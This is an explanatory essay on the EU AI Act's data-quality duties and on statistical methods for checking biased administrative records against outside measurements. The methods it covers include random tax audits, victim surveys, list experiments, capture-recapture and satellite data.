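The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that authorities use to decide on benefits, assess a person's risk of offending or evaluate asylum claims, and those that lenders use to score credit. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also document where the data came from and what they assume the data measure. They must look for gaps and for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

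The duty to state what the data measure may be the most useful here, because it requires a developer to write down that the data use arrests as a proxy for offences. But the Act doesn't require anyone to test that assumption against an independent source. Ceccon and colleagues note that it leaves the method of checking for bias completely open. A developer could compare error rates on the agency's own files, find no difference and report that the data had passed.

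These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for such systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The delay covers credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market by the new date may have longer, because the Act includes a grace period. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the amendment clarified the scope of that period. The amendment may also help auditors, who can't compare errors between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

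A separate ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the amendment left it in place. It forbids AI that relies solely on profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It doesn't forbid AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A score that also uses someone's proven offences would probably fall outside the ban and count as high-risk instead. PredPol and similar programs score squares on a map, not individuals, so the ban doesn't cover them. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention them either.

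## Measuring the damage from outside the data

Developers could often check their records against an independent source, though the AI Act doesn't require them to. An outside measurement estimates the same quantity from a source that the coercion doesn't reach. For example, the St. Louis Fed compared payroll data with the Current Population Survey. Researchers can also investigate randomly chosen people, survey crime victims, use survey methods that hide each person's answer to a sensitive question, compare overlapping lists, or use an instrument's readings in place of an official's reports.

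### Random audits

An agency that wants to know how many people break its rules can investigate a random sample, whatever score its model gives them. The sample size it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

where *p* is the expected rate, *E* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. To estimate a rate of about 5 percent to within one percentage point, the agency needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 cases. A city with 50,000 claimants needs nearly as many as a country with 5 million. Precision for each group costs more, since ten groups would take about 18,250 cases.

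A much smaller sample can help an agency that knows almost nothing about its overall breach rate. The agency with 1,000 claimants investigated 200, found 40 breaches and could conclude only that the overall rate was between 4 and 84 percent. Suppose it now investigates 100 of the other 800 at random and finds 8 breaches. It can estimate 64 breaches among the 800 and 104 among all 1,000, a rate of 10.4 percent, give or take 4 points.

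Randomly selected cases can also be used to test a model. If 1,825 of them contain 91 breaches, and the model would have flagged 30 of those 91 people, it flags about a third of rule-breakers, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The IRS selects some returns at random within set groups of taxpayers, and its examiners check them almost line by line. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used 71,878 of these audits from tax years 2010 to 2014 to study how the agency picks people for ordinary audits.

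The IRS doesn't record race, so researchers estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods, and checked the method against voter records from North Carolina. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The gap was nearly as large among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-paid workers. Software picked about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns, and no one reviewed its choices.

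Ordinary audits measure underpayment only among the people the IRS chose to audit, so they couldn't show whether Black claimants underpaid more. Using the random audits, Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts and found that the IRS had audited Black claimants more often at every level of underpayment.

They then simulated different selection rules on the random cases. Selecting for wrongly claimed credits, as the IRS says its main EITC program does, picked Black claimants more often than others, while selecting for the most unpaid tax picked them less often. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and those people were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns seemed more likely to include children who didn't qualify. The skew therefore came largely from the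 choice of label, but not entirely, because the real gap was larger than differences in wrongly claimed credits would imply.

A random audit may miss cash wages that left no trace, and it misses people who never file. The study's main dataset included only returns with valid Social Security numbers, so its results don't cover ITIN filers, who have more reason than most to fear the government.

Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. At a 5 percent breach rate, about 1,734 of the 1,825 people investigated would be innocent. In 2014 the IRS conducted about two-thirds of EITC audits before paying the refund, which it typically withholds until the audit ends. People who don't reply to such an audit usually lose the money, and the average credit that year was $2,122. Audits can also discourage eligible people from claiming at all, and the next random sample of claimants would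 miss them. An agency could reduce the harm by paying refunds on time and not penalizing people for what it finds. Amsterdam similarly re-examined flagged applications without consequences for the applicants.

### Victim surveys and police records

Victim surveys, such as Bogotá's, estimate how much crime the police never hear about. According to the latest figures from the US National Crime Victimization Survey, the police heard about 48 percent of violent crimes and 30 percent of property crimes, but the share varied a great deal by offence (Tapp and Coen 2025, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*).

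| Crime | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

Suppose a city has 1,000 car thefts and 1,000 other thefts in a year. The police will hear about roughly 750 of the car thefts and 250 of the others, so a model trained on their files will treat car theft as three times as common. Dividing each count by the share of those thefts that people report recovers the true total for the whole city but, as in the Bogotá simulation, not for each street.

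The correction also requires the recording rate, the share of reported crimes that police record, which inspections like those in England and Wales can supply. If victims report 48 percent of crimes and officers record 90 percent of those, about 43 percent of crimes appear in police records.

The robbery row shows how unstable a reporting share can be. A department with 1,000 recorded robberies would estimate about 2,360 real ones with the 2023 share and 1,360 with the 2024 share. Robbery victims probably did not become so much more willing to call the police in one year while rape victims became so much less willing, even though the change is statistically significant in the official tests. Only half the usual sample answered the questionnaire behind these figures in 2024. At 2.2 robberies per 1,000 people, that half-sample would have included a couple of hundred robberies at most.

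The other half of the sample answered a new questionnaire. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report that it produced an estimate of 8.2 million violent crimes for 2024, compared with 6.7 million from the old one. Households received one version or the other at random, so the new questions probably account for most of the difference. The new estimate was 62 percent higher for rape and sexual assault but hardly different for robbery. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the gaps were generally larger for crimes that victims tend not to report. Victims who don't tell the police about a crime evidently often don't tell an interviewer either, unless the questions draw it out. Corrections based on the old survey were therefore probably too small for those crimes.

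The survey also excludes children under 12, prisoners and homeless people, as Lohr (2025) points out in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*. In 2025 only 53 percent of eligible households completed interviews, and 78 percent of the eligible people in those households took part, about 41 percent overall. If people who fear the police also avoid government interviewers, the survey will overstate the share of crime reported to police. And because it relies on victims, it can't count drug sales.

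### Questions that hide the answer

A survey can protect people who fear the question itself. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, in which chance partly decides what each person says. In one version, a researcher asks 1,000 benefit claimants whether they left income off their last form. Each claimant rolls a die that the interviewer can't see. Those who roll a 1 say "yes" regardless, those who roll a 6 say "no" regardless, and everyone else tells the truth. If λ is the share who say "yes" and π is the share who left income off, then

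λ = 1/6 + (4/6)π, so π = (λ − 1/6) / (4/6)

If 250 people say "yes", λ is 0.25 and the estimate is 12.5 percent. Nobody can tell which of the 250 said "yes" only because of their die roll.

This protection makes the estimate less precise, so the researcher needs nearly four times as many people as with a direct question that everyone answers honestly. It is also incomplete, because about 104 of the 250 people who say "yes" would have left income off. A "yes" therefore raises the probability that a claimant did so from 12.5 percent to 42, and a frightened claimant who rolls a 1 may say "no" anyway. If a fifth of those who roll a 1 do this, the estimate drops to 7.5 percent.

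A list experiment is easier to explain to people. The researcher randomly splits a sample in half, then shows one group a list of three politicians and the other group the same list plus a sensitive name. The researcher asks each person how many people on their list they support, but not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who support the added name.

In *Is Putin’s popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used a list experiment to measure support for Vladimir Putin in Russia in early 2015. Respondents said how many politicians on a list they supported, without saying which ones. Those shown three politicians supported 1.11 on average, and those shown the same three plus Putin supported 1.92. The difference implies that about 81 percent supported Putin, compared with 86 percent who said so when asked directly. The researchers took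 this as evidence that his popularity was mostly sincere.

The same team repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022 and reported the results in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023). This time the gap was much larger, which could have meant that a fifth of Russians were hiding their opposition. But the team had also run placebo lists, with names that people have little reason to lie about, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro and Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982.

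| | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% | 23 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Since Russians presumably weren't afraid to admit disliking Brezhnev, the gap in his row probably comes from the method. People seem to undercount as a list gets longer, which Frye and colleagues call artificial deflation. Subtracting the placebo gap leaves 1 point of possible falsification about Putin in 2021 and 7 in 2022, both well within the margin of error. The subtraction assumes people undercount every name equally, which may be wrong. For opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the two methods gave nearly the same answer in two of three trials. Either people undercounted him less, or they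 hid some of their support for him when asked directly.

The researchers tentatively conclude that Putin was about as popular as the polls indicated. They now recommend placebo lists for all such studies and say they might have made strong but wrong claims without them. The method is also imprecise. With about 1,600 people in each survey, the list estimates had margins of error of around 10 points, compared with about 2 for the direct question.

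Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, used list experiments in an online survey in China. They tested four standard questions about support for the government and found self-censorship of 16 to 22 percentage points. Their 2019 version gave a higher figure. According to *Making the List*, by Nicholson and Huang, it found that the share of people who lacked confidence in the central government was 25 percentage points higher than the share who said so when asked directly. Nicholson and Huang also found that Chinese people overstate their support, but that most still trusted the central government after correcting for the overstatement.

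The gap of 16 to 25 points in China is close to the Russian gap for Brezhnev, so undercounting could explain much of it. The differences between groups may be more reliable if all groups undercount about equally. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. A model trained on direct answers would then overestimate how content young city-dwellers are compared with older villagers.

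Even in a list experiment, an answer can reveal a person's views. Someone who supports none of the four politicians has to answer "zero", which shows that they don't support Putin. Interviewers have also seen people count the items on their fingers. Because the method hides individual answers, it can correct a model's average but can't supply a true label for anyone.

### Overlapping lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many people two lists have both missed. Biologists developed it to count animals that they caught, marked and released. Suppose a charity has the names of 200 undocumented workers in a city, a clinic has 150, and 30 names appear on both. The charity's list then includes 30 of the clinic's 150 people, or 20 percent. If it also includes 20 percent of everyone else, the total is

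*N* = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists name 320 different people, so about 680 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither. Because only 30 people are on both, the margin of error is about 300 either way.

Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to Britain's Home Office, used a version with several lists in 2014 to estimate the number of modern slavery victims. The police, local authorities, charities and other bodies knew of 2,744 potential victims from 2013. He estimated from the overlap between their lists that there were 10,000 to 13,000 in total.

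The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other, which is false when some people avoid lists altogether. Suppose that 500 of the city's 1,000 undocumented workers stay away from every organisation that keeps names. If the charity has 200 of the other 500 and the clinic has 150, the expected overlap is 40 percent of 150, or 60. The formula then gives 200 × 150 / 60, or 500, which leaves out everyone who avoids lists.

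Fear can also raise the estimate. If the charity's clients hear that the clinic shares data and half of those who would have gone there stay away, the overlap may fall to 15 and the estimate rises towards 2,000. False names also raise it. If 6 of the 30 people on both lists gave the clinic an alias, the analyst will find 24 matches and estimate 1,250.

In capture-recapture, an analyst with three or more lists can test whether some pairs overlap more than chance would predict and adjust for it. However many lists there are, estimating how many people are on none of them requires an assumption about those people. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that few people are hiding.

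### Instruments that replace the official

Sometimes an instrument can replace an official whose career depends on the measurement. China began automating its air-quality stations in the 2010s, after years of local officials handling the readings. Michael Greenstone and three other economists reported in 2022 that recorded PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air, jumped by 35 percent as soon as a city automated and stayed high. Real pollution is unlikely to have risen that much in so many cities on exactly the days their monitors changed. A station that went from reporting 100 units just before the switch to 135 just after had been leaving out about a quarter of the pollution.

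Poorer cities and more polluted ones had understated their pollution the most. A model trained on the old readings would have rated those cities as cleaner than they were and underestimated the harm to residents' health.

Officials can still interfere with an automatic instrument. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into monitors to lower the readings.

Satellite measurements are much harder for governments to interfere with than official statistics. In 2022, the economist Luis Martínez compared the economic growth that governments reported with the growth in night-time light that satellites recorded, and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. To see how the comparison works, suppose that in democracies, a 10 percent increase in light usually comes with 3 percent growth in reported GDP. If autocracies report about 4 percent growth for the same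 increase in light, their figures are a third too high.

Night lights are a rough proxy for economic growth, since a country can grow through farming or banking without getting much brighter. If autocracies tended to grow in these ways, honest figures would show the same pattern. Martínez found that differences in economic structure and electrification did not explain the pattern. The overstatement was limited to parts of GDP that depend on the government's own information and outsiders can't easily check. His result is an average, so it can't show that a particular government lied in a particular year.

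Few coerced records can be checked against an independent measurement, but laboratories can estimate a city's cocaine use from residues in its sewage. Those estimates would be a better check on drug arrest records than data from more arrests.

### Which method reveals which distortion

Each method detects some distortions and misses others, so the choice depends on what an auditor suspects.

| Method | Distortion it can reveal | What it misses |
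|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Selection among people on file, and false entries that an examiner can check | People who never filed |
| Victim surveys | Evasion by victims who don't report, and crimes that police leave out | Crimes without a victim, and people who avoid surveys |
| Randomised response and list experiments | Falsified answers and opinions | Which individuals gave them |
| Capture-recapture | Evasion of a particular list | People who avoid every list |
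| Replacement instruments | Falsification by collectors | Anything that isn't physical |

Combining methods helps when an auditor suspects more than one distortion. A benefits agency could audit claimants at random to find out how many misreport, and commission an anonymous survey of families who qualify but don't claim.

### When the authority doesn't want the answer

Random audits are the hardest method to run against an agency's wishes, because only the agency has the files and the legal power to investigate. The IRS restricted what Elzayn and colleagues could publish about how it selects returns, even though some of them were economists at the IRS and the Treasury. But a legislature can force an agency to produce the data. US law requires agencies to measure how much they pay out wrongly, which in effect obliges the IRS to keep auditing some EITC returns at random. A court or a national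 audit office could order similar audits for a fraud model.

Outsiders can run surveys if the government tolerates them. The Levada Center, an independent pollster that the Russian government has labelled a "foreign agent", did the interviews for Frye and colleagues. Robinson and Tannenberg surveyed people in China online. Charities and clinics can keep their own lists, although police who seize them gain a new source of names.

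Some measurements can be made without the government's permission. Martínez used satellite images that any researcher can obtain. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings from its own air monitor, over the objections of Chinese officials. But such measurements depend on their funders. The US State Department stopped publishing its embassies' readings in March 2025, citing a lack of funds.

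### When people fear the measurement

An outside measurement can be distorted in the same way as the original record if people fear it as much. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested how easily this happens with an online survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Some read a reminder that the government might have access to their online activity, some read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, and the rest read neither. The reminder lowered the response rate on sensitive questions by about 3 percentage points. The assurance had no detectable effect.

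The reminder had an effect of about 6 points among people who followed foreign media and under 1 point among others, so it silenced those with the most information. The overall effect of three points is small, but everyone in the survey already lived under surveillance, so the experiment measures only the effect of one more reminder. Participants had also clicked on an advertisement to take part, and the people most afraid had probably ignored it.

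In the United States, the American Community Survey asks whether each person is a citizen. *Credible Interval Estimates of the Size and Legal Composition* (Mira and Bollinger, 2022) reports that the share of blank answers rose from 2 percent in 2009 to 7.4 percent in 2019. Part of the rise occurred because the Census Bureau introduced an online form in 2013 and cut back on follow-up calls. But when the bureau's researchers linked answers to government records, they found that noncitizens were more likely than citizens to skip the question.

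The bureau fills in blank answers by assuming they are missing at random. Mira and Bollinger dropped that assumption and calculated the range consistent with the recorded answers alone. After accounting for blanks in every question that analysts use to infer legal status, they found that the undocumented population could be anywhere from 7.3 to 23.3 million, compared with the usual estimate of about 11 million. That range is too wide to be much use for planning a school, but it shows how much the usual estimate depends on an assumption about people who didn't answer.

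If Karpa's result holds elsewhere, a promise of confidentiality is unlikely to bring frightened people back. Researchers can change who asks, collect no names or addresses, and destroy the files as soon as they have the totals. They can also use sources that need no answer from the people concerned, such as sewage tests or employers' payroll totals.
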